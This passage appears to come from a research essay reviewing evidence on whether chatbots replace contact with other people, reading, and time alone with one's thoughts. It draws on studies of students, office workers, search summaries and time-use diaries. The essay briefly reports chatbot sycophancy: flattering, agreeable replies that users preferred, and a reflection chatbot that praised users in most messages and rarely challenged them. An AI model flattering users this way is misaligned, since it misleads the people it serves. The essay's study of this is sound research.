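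However, their time with other people did not fall. Three weeks may be too short for a change in whom people want to ask to affect how often they meet. People may also spend as much time with a friend after they stop asking her for advice, though the friendship would lose some of its substance.

Language models tend to agree with their users, so the researchers added a second step that removed approving language from the neutral chatbot's replies. This made it less flattering than most chatbots people use. Ordinary chatbots probably fall between the neutral and flattering versions, so their effect relative to a neutral one may be smaller than these results suggest. The topics also involved doubtful decisions, where flattery matters most.

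Users may not want a less flattering chatbot. When 500 people tried three chatbots in a blind comparison, 55 percent chose to continue with the agreeable one rather than the neutral one or the one that challenged them. They tended to choose it because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to, rather than because it gave better advice. In the three-week trial, people with weaker social networks were no more susceptible to the effects than others, so the effects may not be limited to people with few friends.

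### Students who stop asking

Computing students took up chatbots early, and their courses keep records of who asks for help. The per-student figures below are calculated from those in *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026) for a second-level programming course.

| Semester | Students | Forum posts per student | Office-hour interactions per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 433 | 1.9 | Not available |
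| Autumn 2023 | 619 | 2.0 | Not available |
| Spring 2024 | 571 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | 597 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 480 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 442 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Forum posts per student fell by about 60 percent in two years, and office-hour interactions fell by half between spring 2024 and spring 2025. There was no comparison group, so changes in the assignments or teaching staff could have contributed. The figures also don't show whether students asked each other for help instead.

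Office-hour interactions partly recovered in autumn 2025, the first semester in which the course officially allowed chatbots. This is harder to explain if chatbots simply replace teachers. *To Police or to Guide* (Gu, Santo and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 13 American instructors, suggests a possible explanation. Six of them had noticed fewer students at office hours, and the researchers think shame is part of the reason. A student who has submitted code written by a chatbot may avoid a teacher who could ask her to explain it. Permission to use chatbots would ease that fear. But the course also began to allow retakes that semester, which gave students another reason to come.

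Some lost contact may not matter much. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), one professor reported far fewer emails and office-hour visits about course logistics after giving the course's chatbot the syllabus and course materials. Questions about deadlines rarely lead to friendship, although a shy student might find it easier to start with one than with a harder question.

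Contact between students may matter more for friendship. Hou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities in 2024. Thirteen described chatbots coming between students who asked for help and those who gave it. One student said that when someone is struggling, classmates now respond, "Oh, just ChatGPT that instead." Another, who had never used a chatbot, said that when she asked friends for help, they sent her code from ChatGPT. So even students who avoid chatbots can lose help from other people.

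Students also described their class group chats going quiet. This affects more than the person who would have asked, because a question in a group chat helps everyone who was wondering the same thing and shows them they aren't alone in being confused. One student missed the camaraderie of struggling through an assignment with a friend, but said he no longer asked friends about problems ChatGPT could solve.

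These interviews explain how contact might disappear but not how often it does. The interviewers asked directly whether AI had affected students' social lives, which may have led students to blame it for changes it didn't cause. Hou and colleagues describe the evidence as anecdotal. One student still asked friends for their solutions because he liked seeing different styles of programming, which he compared to handwriting.

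Chatbots were not the main source of help in a larger study either. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), computing students ranked online search and friends above AI, and high school students ranked friends and classmates first. AI's rise as a source of help also seemed to have levelled off after 2023–24. But these rankings don't measure how often students ask their friends for help, so students could be asking them less than before while still ranking them above AI.

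### Questions at work

Chow and colleagues tested whether using AI for a task makes people less likely to involve a colleague afterwards. They gave 248 American office workers ten short scenarios each. In every scenario, the worker was preparing a presentation due the same day and did part of it either alone or with AI. Participants rated how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback.

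On average, their ratings were 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale when they had used AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41), followed by checking a piece of work (0.26). The drops for seeking reassurance (0.17) and looking up facts (0.12) were smaller and could have been due to chance.

Asking colleagues for facts may have changed little because people already preferred not to bother them with it. People most wanted a colleague for reassurance, with or without AI. AI was more likely to replace colleagues in brainstorming, perhaps because it is hard to know when a list of ideas is good enough. A chatbot's list can look complete, so the worker sees no need to ask anyone else, even though a colleague might have thought of something different. Some participants in the deactivation experiment went back to brainstorming with colleagues while they were without AI.

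Participants were also more willing to involve a colleague when they had used AI in a workspace that colleagues could see, with ratings 0.31 points higher than when they had used it privately. Some explained that a colleague would already know the background and could see that they had tried to solve the problem themselves. This suggests that the loss depends partly on how employers set up chatbots. But colleagues may dislike having to read a long chatbot conversation before helping.

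The experiment measured what participants said they would do in imaginary situations. They used AI at work at least a few times a week, and Chow and colleagues excluded people who distrusted it, so the results may overstate the effect for office workers in general. The same-day deadline also made a quick answer more attractive. In a real office, someone who doesn't need help may still stop to chat.

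Evidence from workplaces is mixed. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reports that its own staff now ask Claude first about things they used to ask colleagues. One employee regretted needing colleagues less and noticed that junior staff asked fewer questions. Staff at an AI company are unusually keen users, so this may be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere or a peculiarity of one firm. About nine in ten software developers in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) reported no change in how often they had meetings, how long they spent in them or how many work emails they wrote. Frequent and infrequent AI users gave similar answers. But these measures leave out quick questions across a desk, so the survey could have missed the contact that chatbots are most likely to replace.

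Chatbots might increase some kinds of contact at work, even if employees ask each other fewer questions. Chow and colleagues cite research in which employees who often used AI were lonelier but also felt a greater need for company, which led them to help colleagues more.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a field experiment with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. Even in the teams with the most access, an average of only 37 percent of close coworkers had it. A worker with Copilot might stop asking colleagues questions but still get many from those without it. If everyone had it, workers could both ask and receive far fewer questions, but the experiment was not designed to show that.

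### Questions to strangers

Public forums give more direct evidence of changes in how people ask each other for help, because they record every question. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release. The decline was concentrated among newer users with few ties to the community. The remaining questions were more complex, as we would expect if people had taken the routine ones to chatbots.

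*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares Reddit communities where people ask factual questions with other communities on the site. After ChatGPT's launch, monthly posts in the question-and-answer communities rose by 5 percent relative to the others. The increase could be due to chance, but the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 3 percent. Another study found an 8 percent decline in Reddit communities that give advice, so the result may depend on which communities researchers choose and what they compare them with.

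Programming questions may have moved to chatbots sooner because a programmer can run a chatbot's code and immediately see whether it works. Someone who asks Reddit which neighbourhood to live in can't test the answer that way and may want to hear from people who live there. The Reddit comparison also covers only the period soon after ChatGPT's launch, when fewer people used chatbots and the answers were worse. Larger changes in the number of posts came later. If account age matters as much as the deactivation experiment suggests, the first months would be too early to show whether people were losing the habit of asking one another.

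## Whether chatbots replace reading

A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of opening Stack Overflow gives up some reading as well as some contact with strangers. She reads only the chatbot's reply, not the question, the competing answers or the argument below them.

Chatbots could replace different kinds of reading in different ways. Someone who reads novels in bed might spend the time on an interactive story with a Character.AI persona instead. A student can ask for a summary of an assigned chapter instead of reading it, and someone looking up a symptom can read an AI answer without opening any website. The evidence on websites is much better than the evidence on books.

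### Reading for pleasure

Reading for pleasure was declining in the United States long before ChatGPT. *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years* (Bone, Bu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 236,270 diaries from the American Time Use Survey between 2003 and 2023. The share of people who read for pleasure on an average day fell from 28 percent in 2004 to 16 percent in 2023. These figures include e-readers and audiobooks but probably leave out most news and blogs read on phones and computers, so some of the decline may reflect reading that moved online.

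Children also read for fun less often than they used to. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026) reports on about 15,000 nine-year-olds and 16,000 thirteen-year-olds. In both age groups, the share who read for fun almost every day was far lower than in 1984. It had not changed significantly since the previous survey, which was in 2022 for nine-year-olds and 2023 for thirteen-year-olds.

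| Measure (United States) | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 15 and over who read for pleasure on a given day | 28% (2004) | 16% (2023) |
| Average minutes a day, including people who did not read | 23 (2004) | 16 (2025) |
| Nine-year-olds who read for fun almost every day | 53% (1984), 42% (2020) | 37% (early 2025) |
| Thirteen-year-olds who read for fun almost every day | 35% (1984), 17% (2020) | 14% (late 2024) |

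The timing rules out chatbots as the cause of most of this decline. The share of people who read on a given day fell by about 3 percent a year. At that rate, it would have gone from 28 percent in 2004 to about 16 percent in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, which is about where it was. Average reading time had already fallen to about 16 minutes by 2022, judging by the separate figures for men and women in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *It's Read Across America Day!* (2026). The Bureau's *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026) puts it at 17 minutes in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Young people show no sign of a fall either, with those aged 15 to 24 averaging 8 or 9 minutes in 2024 and about 10 in 2025.

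Surveys about books show a similar pattern. According to the National Endowment for the Arts' *Federal Data on Reading for Pleasure*, the share of adults who had read at least one book in the past year fell from 54.6 percent in 2012 to 48.5 percent in 2022. YouGov's *Most Americans didn't read many books in 2025* puts the figure at 59 percent for 2025, similar to YouGov's results for the previous two years. The two organisations use different methods, so YouGov's higher figure doesn't mean reading has recovered.

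Chatbots could still be reducing reading even though the averages are stable. If the average adult's 16 minutes a day with AI came out of every leisure activity in proportion to the time spent on it, reading would fall by 0.8 minutes a day. The diary survey would probably miss a loss that small, because its margin of error on a year-to-year change in reading is about two minutes. Reading might also have recovered after 2022 if chatbots had not arrived. The children's figures were published in June 2026 but come from surveys between October 2024 and March 2025, so they miss any effect of children's chatbot use since then.

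A small daily loss can still matter to someone who reads little. By the same calculation, a person who uses chatbots for 30 minutes a day would lose about a minute and a half of reading a day, or nine hours a year. That is enough time to read a long novel, and the median American read only two books in 2025. CBS News' *A third of Americans say they're reading fewer books* reports a June 2026 poll in which many people said they had cut back. Someone who went from ten books a year to five would still count as a reader in YouGov's figures. However, people's memories of how much they used to read are unreliable, and the poll doesn't show what replaced the books.

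The diaries also show that average reading time fell because fewer people read on a given day. Bone and colleagues found that those who did read spent longer on it in 2023 than in 2003, 97 minutes against 83, perhaps because occasional readers had stopped and mostly keen ones remained. If chatbots reduce reading in the same way, more people will skip reading on a given day, for example by using a phone at bedtime instead, rather than read for a few minutes less.

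None of these surveys links a person's reading to their use of chatbots, and Bone and colleagues did not test whether other media had displaced reading. Panel studies or randomised trials could test directly whether chatbots displace reading, but there are none on reading for pleasure, so it is unknown how much of the time people spend with chatbots, if any, would otherwise have gone to novels.

### Summaries of set texts

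Students have a stronger reason to let a chatbot replace a text, because they may need only the information in it. K-12 Dive, a news site about American schools, reports that 90 percent of middle and high school English teachers surveyed by the research organisation RAND still assigned at least one whole book in 2024–25. But the survey doesn't show how many students read the books.

Chatbot summaries can reduce the time people spend reading or change what they read in that time. Suppose a student has eight papers to read for a seminar and used to skim all of them in four hours. With a chatbot, she might read eight summaries in half an hour and stop. Or she might use the summaries to choose the two most useful papers and spend the other three and a half hours reading them properly. In the second case, she opens only two papers but reads for as long as before, and probably more carefully.

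*Supporting Students' Reading and Cognition with AI* analyses logs of 124 sessions in which students in one undergraduate course used AI tools to help with assigned readings. The logs give some reason to worry about how students read.

 

*Supporting Students' Reading and Cognition with AI* (2025) sorts students' prompts by how much thought each required, from recalling a term to evaluating an argument. It reports that the students drifted towards more passive reading over several weeks. The prompts don't show how many pages students read, and students who skipped the text may have had no reason to take part.

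A summary can also add to reading. *GenAIReading* (2025) tracked people's eye movements as they read digital textbooks with AI-generated summaries. Text summaries took extra time to read, while picture summaries took almost none and left more time for the main text. Both improved test performance. But participants had the full text in front of them and were there to read it, whereas a student at home can stop after the summary.

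AI seems to have broadened what researchers look at. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, Bing users accessed books at a 26 percent higher rate. Scientists who adopted language models also became 12 percent more likely to cite books than those who did not. This is probably because AI can find a relevant passage deep inside a long text. But neither figure measures how much people read, since someone sent straight to a page may read only that page, and a scientist can cite a book without opening it.

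These three studies show changes in how people approach texts and which texts they find. None compared the total time spent reading for study or work with and without AI, so they can't show whether that time fell or went to other texts.

### Answers above the links

Researchers can measure the effect of AI on visits to websites much more directly. Google now places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the results of many searches. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up. More than 95 percent of participants noticed no change or were unsure.

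About 42 percent of searches produced a summary, which the extension hid from one group. People who saw the summary clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times per search, 38 percent less than the 0.61 average for those who didn't. When a search produced no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often. This is strong evidence that the summaries themselves kept people from opening websites. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page.

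The overall loss was smaller because most searches had no summary. If people click about 0.65 times in searches without a summary, visits across all searches would be down by about 15 percent. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) finds that visits to English Wikipedia articles also fell by about 15 percent, with the largest falls for articles on culture.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked on a result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. The type of question probably explains little of this gap. Google may show summaries for questions that need only a short answer, but when Agarwal and Sen hid the summaries in their experiment, people clicked nearly as often in those searches as in others.

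Chatbots send people to websites less often than Google searches do. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses browsing records from home computers in the United States between October 2024 and July 2025. People went on to an outside website in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google searches. The figures aren't directly comparable, because many people open ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting an email, which would not have led them to a website anyway.

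Changes in searching are therefore more informative. Five to seven months after households started using ChatGPT, their use of ordinary search engines had fallen by about 39 percent of its earlier level, relative to households that adopted ChatGPT later. Households chose when to start, so something else that changed at the same time may have contributed to the drop. Shi and colleagues also studied a change whose timing households did not choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Ordinary searches did not change detectably overall, but they fell by 36 percent, or 3.7 a week, among households that had previously searched relatively little. If 31 percent of the lost searches would have led to a website, each of these households made only about one fewer website visit a week on its home computer.

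### From clicks to minutes

A lost click is not a fixed amount of lost reading. Someone might have left the page after five seconds or read it for ten minutes. The time people spend reading source pages depends on three quantities:

time on source pages = searches × pages opened per search × time per page

AI answers can change how much time people spend reading, with other people and alone with their thoughts. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's website in October and November 2024. Some saw only ordinary search results, while others also saw an AI answer above the results, with links to up to five articles.

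| Effect of AI answers | Google, searches with a summary | The Washington Post's own search |
|---|---|---|
| Searches per person | No clear change | +29% |
| Pages opened per search | −38% | −18% |
| Time per page opened | No clear difference | About the same |
| Implied time on source pages | About −38% | About +6% |

Readers at the Post opened 18 percent fewer articles per search but searched 29 percent more often, so they opened 6 percent more articles in total. Their time on article pages also rose by about 6 percent, from 304 to 323 seconds per reader. Counting only clicks per search would have suggested that they were reading less.

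The Post result may not apply to Google or ChatGPT. People who search a newspaper's website already want to read that newspaper, and every link in the answer led to another of its articles. Readers with AI answers spent about a minute longer on the site, which they may otherwise have spent reading a rival newspaper or a book. Readers with and without AI answers differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

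Google's summaries probably do reduce the time people spend reading websites. Agarwal and Sen later reported that people who clicked through to a website spent about as long there whether or not they had seen a summary. If summaries had mostly replaced quick visits, the remaining visits should have been longer on average. The lost visits therefore seem to have been about as long as the others, though the experiment may have been too small to reveal a modest difference.

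Even so, people read the summary, which makes up for some of the lost text. Time on a page also overstates how much people read. Readers at the Post spent 0.15 seconds on a page for each word of the article, or 400 words a minute. Few people read that fast, so many must have skipped parts or left before the end. Much of the web reading that AI answers replace is therefore skimming.

### Whether chatting counts as reading

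Using a chatbot is arguably a form of reading. Someone who spends 15 minutes of a half-hour session reading replies at 240 words a minute reads 3,600 words, about the length of a short chapter. A time diary would probably record the session as computer use, so reading could appear to fall even if people read as many words as before. The same is true of news websites, and Bone and colleagues suggest that researchers consider whether to count online reading as reading for pleasure.

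The usual reply is that staying with one long text is a different activity from using a chatbot. A novelist can make a reader wait 200 pages to learn why a character lied, and a historian can spend a chapter on evidence the reader would never have thought to ask about. The reader has to remember what came earlier and put up with being bored or confused for a while. A chatbot user can change the subject at any moment, and each reply answers her latest question.

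The length of sessions supports this distinction. Americans who read for pleasure on a given day in 2023 did so for a median of 60 minutes, while the British children whose devices Ofcom tracked usually opened ChatGPT for a minute or two. Adults may have longer conversations, and spending three hours on an interactive story takes sustained concentration. But the user is also writing the story as she goes, which may be good for her in other ways without giving her practice in following someone else's.

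AI answers may lead people to read about more topics, even if they spend less time on each text. In the Post experiment, readers with AI answers each covered the equivalent of 5.6 equally read topics, compared with 4.6 for readers without them. For someone who wants to keep up with the news, that breadth could be more useful than finishing one long article.

It is less certain whether the difference between chatting and sustained reading matters for people's minds. Bone and colleagues note that it is unclear whether all kinds of reading are equally beneficial, and suggest that non-fiction may do less than fiction for imagination and for understanding other people. If so, the loss depends on what kind of reading the chatbot replaced. Someone who asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle instead of skimming three websites gives up very little sustained reading. Someone who chats for an hour in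 the evening instead of reading a novel may read as many words but miss following one story to its end.

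## Whether chatbots replace time alone with one's thoughts

Solitary reflection means working through a feeling, a decision or an idea without another party, and it includes writing in a journal and letting one's mind wander. A chatbot counts as another party because its replies influence what the person thinks next. Reading a novel or a chatbot's reply differs from solitary reflection because the reader is following words that came from elsewhere.

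Reflection is different from being alone. A person can decide whether to leave a job while riding a crowded bus, or watch television alone without reflecting. Reflection is also different from loneliness, which is the feeling of having too little company.

Chatbots could change how people reflect without reducing the time they spend on it. *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines its title term as the capacity to interpret one's own experiences autonomously. Someone who asks a chatbot why she quarrelled with her sister might think about the quarrel for as long as she would have without it, but accept the chatbot's explanation instead of finding her own.

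### "Relaxing and thinking" in the time diaries

The nearest official measure of time alone with one's thoughts is the "relaxing and thinking" category in the American Time Use Survey. In 2025, Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 21 minutes a day on it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. People aged 25 to 34 averaged 15 minutes, and those aged 65 and over averaged 34.

The average in Bureau of Labor Statistics data is higher than it was before chatbots. It was 17 minutes in 2010 (*Leisure time on an average day*) and about 19 in 2019, judging by the separate figures for men and women (*Men spent 5.5 hours per day in leisure activities, women 4.9 hours*, 2020). It rose by 7 minutes during the pandemic (*Time spent in leisure and sports activities increased by 32 minutes*, 2021) and was 23 minutes in 2023 (*Time spent in leisure and sports activities for the civilian population*).

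The fall of about two minutes between 2023 and 2025 could be chance. The rough calculation used for socialising gives a margin of error of about 1.5 minutes on a change between two years, but the real margin is wider. The figures for young people, who might be expected to lose the most, vary too much from year to year to show a trend. Those aged 20 to 24 averaged at least 18 minutes in 2023 and 12 in 2025, but they also averaged about 11 in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Among everyone aged 15 to 24, the average rose from 13 minutes in 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Average hours per day spent in selected leisure and sports activities*) to 18 in 2025.

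Any effect of chatbots on this average would probably be too small to detect. At Wallsten's ratio for relaxing and thinking, 16 minutes a day with AI would displace 0.6 minutes of that time. If AI took time from every leisure activity in proportion, it would displace 1.1 minutes.

A larger problem is that the category misses most reflection, because only the main activity counts. Planning a difficult conversation counts as grooming if it happens in the shower and as travel if it happens on the way to work. Lying awake worrying counts as sleep, and praying counts as a religious activity.

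The "relaxing and thinking" category seems mostly to record long periods of rest. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*, only 20 percent of people reported any on an average day in 2025, and they averaged an hour and 43 minutes. Adults aged 25 and over without a high school diploma averaged 46 minutes a day, counting days with none, compared with 13 minutes for those with a university degree. The less educated group probably doesn't reflect three and a half times as much. They may have more unoccupied time, since people without jobs also recorded more relaxing and thinking than people with jobs.

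### Why idle time gives way easily

Few people plan to stare out of a window, so Himmelweit would expect them to give up this kind of marginal time first. In 2014 the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues published experiments in *Science* that seemed to show that many people dislike being left with their thoughts. Participants sat alone in a room for 6 to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think. On average, they rated their enjoyment at about 5 on a nine-point scale.

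In the best-known experiment, participants spent 15 minutes alone with their thoughts and could give themselves an electric shock during that time. Of the 42 who had earlier said they would pay to avoid the shock, 18 shocked themselves at least once. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they shocked themselves.

Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, looked at the same data and disagreed. The average participant rated thinking around the middle of the enjoyment scale, which was labelled "somewhat enjoyable". Those who shocked themselves had enjoyed thinking about as much as those who didn't. Of the 18 who shocked themselves, 14 mentioned curiosity or interest when asked why, and four mentioned boredom. Across nine other studies with more than 4,300 people, mind-wandering was mildly pleasant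 on average.

Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues wrote in their reply, *Would you fund this movie?* (2014), that they had expected people to enjoy thinking. They were surprised when participants did not enjoy it very much, even with time to prepare and choose their topics.

Later experiments confirmed the behaviour but not the original explanation. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, between 63 and 89 percent of participants gave themselves shocks. Helping people think of pleasant or unpleasant things changed how they felt about the session but had no significant effect on whether they shocked themselves, so escaping bad thoughts was probably not their main reason for doing it.

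People who don't dislike thinking may still turn to a chatbot instead if they find it more interesting. In another of Wilson's experiments, people who could watch a show, play a game, read or browse the web enjoyed themselves more than people who could only think. But phones already offered most of those activities before chatbots existed, so someone who opens ChatGPT in a queue may be giving up five minutes of Instagram rather than time spent thinking.

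The Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey of companion users gives some indirect evidence. It found that 39 percent had used AI when bored or while doing something else. The question's examples were driving and preparing a meal, which both leave the mind fairly free to wander. One respondent wrote, "Whatever thoughts come to mind I can share with my little robot buddy." However, the question combined boredom with multitasking, and didn't ask what people would have done or thought about without AI.

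Half of companion users use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings, 26 percent have used it to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs, and 21 percent to explore their identity and sense of self-worth. Some of them would otherwise have thought about these questions alone, while others would have asked a friend or put the questions off indefinitely.

### Interrupting a thought or starting one

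Suppose a man leaves a meeting feeling uneasy and asks a chatbot whether his manager was annoyed with him. It suggests that she was probably under pressure, and he feels better before he has worked out what was bothering him. If he had walked home without his phone, he might have realised that he was uneasy because he had promised something he couldn't deliver.

This loss could matter even if he would not have enjoyed the walk. Fox and colleagues cite research in which people saw their spontaneous thoughts as a source of insight into themselves, and suggest that such thoughts may help solve problems. A chatbot's wording can also replace the user's own. In one study, people who used DiaryMate, a tool for writing journal entries with a language model, adopted the model's way of describing their emotions.

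On the other hand, he might never have thought about the meeting again. People on their own can repeat the same thoughts or avoid a subject for years. A chatbot's question about exactly what he had promised could help him notice the problem. If he would otherwise have watched television that evening, the conversation adds reflection instead of replacing it, although he is not reflecting alone.

The chatbot's style probably affects which of these happens. *Thinking Assistants* (2023) describes a laboratory study in which 80 people used different kinds of conversational assistant for help with decisions. Assistants that combined questions with expert advice guided them better than ones that only asked questions, only gave advice, or did neither. Since everyone had some kind of assistant, we can learn little from the result about how well people would have decided by thinking on their own.

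### Chatbots compared with written reflection

Recent experiments have compared talking to a chatbot with answering set questions in writing. Serena Soh and colleagues asked young adults to spend four days thinking about their careers, and randomly assigned them either to talk to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o or to answer nearly identical questions on a form. The first study had 165 students, and the second recruited 277 people from across the United States, of whom 224 finished.

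*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme helped in both formats. But in the larger study, chatbot users ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than people who used the form. They had also explored their plans in less depth and had a weaker sense of purpose in life. However, they were more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of options. More doubt might also help someone who had settled on the wrong career.

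The two groups each wrote about 1,400 words, so the chatbot did not reduce how much people wrote. Nepal and colleagues found only two messages in which it gave long, unprompted advice, so it did not do people's thinking for them either.

The chatbot did press people to decide. In the larger study, it asked each person about ten times to settle on a goal, obstacle or next step. When people gave a mixture of options or said they didn't know, it nearly always asked again, whereas people filling in the form could give a vague answer and move on. Those who were asked again then committed less firmly than those who had decided at the first request.

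The more often the chatbot pressed people, the more doubt they had at the end, even after adjusting for their doubt at the start. This is some evidence that a chatbot can cut deliberation short. But people who couldn't make up their minds also received more requests, so their indecision may explain both the requests and the doubt. This link was the only one of 32 to survive correction for multiple tests, and it was not significant in the smaller study.

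The chatbot in the larger study was instructed to ask gently challenging questions and not to approve of everything automatically. It challenged people in 1.2 percent of its messages and praised or reassured them in 52 percent. More than half of participants were never challenged. People thinking alone may not challenge themselves either, but this chatbot rarely did it for them. People who received more praise did no worse than others.

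Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, also included people who received no help. The researchers asked employed adults in the UK and the United States to set three career goals for the coming month. One group first talked to a career coach that ran on Claude, another spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions on similar topics, and a third only typed in their goals. The analysis includes 323 of the 517 people who started.

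| Average result | Chatbot | Written questions | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the task felt like structured reflection | 4.45 | 4.13 | 1.85 |
| How specific the goals were (0 to 4) | 2.04 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Progress towards goals after two weeks (1 to 7) | 3.45 | 3.34 | 3.02 |

The chatbot group made significantly more progress than people with no help, but not significantly more than people who answered the written questions. The difference between people who answered the written questions and people with no help just missed statistical significance. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from spending 20 minutes thinking about good questions, with or without a chatbot.

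The chatbot made people feel more accountable for their progress, which is useful for someone who needs a push. That accountability is also a reason to treat talking with a chatbot as different from solitary reflection, because people thinking alone don't have to answer to anyone for their thoughts.

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared 334 people who talked to a chatbot with 193 who wrote journal entries, on twelve topics ranging from gratitude to depression. The chatbot group was happier afterward than the journaling group on nine of the topics, and the difference was largest on the negative ones. The chatbot's tone was usually more positive than the users', and users' own messages grew more positive as they discussed negative topics.

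People may have felt better after talking to the chatbot because they had come to see the problem differently, or because the chatbot had steered them away from it. The study measured happiness rather than insight, so either is possible. Journaling was also a weak comparison, because people spent about one minute and wrote an average of 12 words on each topic, while each chatbot conversation lasted around five minutes.

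In all these experiments, the researchers told people when to reflect and what to reflect on. The results help someone choose between a chatbot and written questions for a planned exercise, but they are much weaker evidence about the unplanned, unprompted thinking someone might do while walking home from a meeting.

### How to catch people thinking

To test whether chatbots displace everyday reflection, researchers could message people at random times of day. Each message would ask what they were doing just before it arrived, whom they were with, what was on their mind and whether they were trying to work something out. Psychologists already use this method, called thought sampling, to study mind-wandering in daily life. Unlike a time diary, it would record that someone was thinking in the shower, even if she answered a few minutes later.

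The share of messages that catch people reflecting gives an estimate of their total time:

minutes of reflection a day = share of messages × waking minutes

If someone is awake for 16 hours a day and is reflecting when 10 percent of the messages arrive, she reflects for about 96 minutes a day. If using a chatbot for 30 minutes a day lowers that share to 9 percent, she loses 9.6 minutes of reflection. The displacement ratio is then 0.32, meaning she loses 0.32 minutes of reflection for each minute of chatbot use.

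Comparing heavy and light chatbot users in this way would run into the selection problem, because people facing a difficult decision may both think more and use chatbots more. Researchers could instead send the messages during a two-week deactivation experiment. If the people who gave up ChatGPT spent those minutes scrolling through social media, their answers would show it. The messages might interrupt people's thoughts or make people more aware of them, but this would happen in both groups.

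Such a study would be large but feasible. Suppose each person answers six messages a day for two weeks, and the share of time people usually spend reflecting varies between them with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Detecting a drop from 10 to 9 percent would take about 1,200 people in each group. If everyone also answered messages for two weeks beforehand, so that researchers could compare each person's later answers with their earlier ones, about 340 per group might be enough.

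A separate experiment could test whether chatbots replace some of people's own thinking by answering too early. When people bring a personal question to a chatbot, researchers could have a random half of them write down their own view before seeing its reply. A week later, everyone would explain the problem again, and judges who didn't know which group each person was in would compare these explanations with the chatbot's replies. If the explanations from people who wrote first were less similar to the replies, the chatbot's early answers had probably been replacing some of the other group's thinking.
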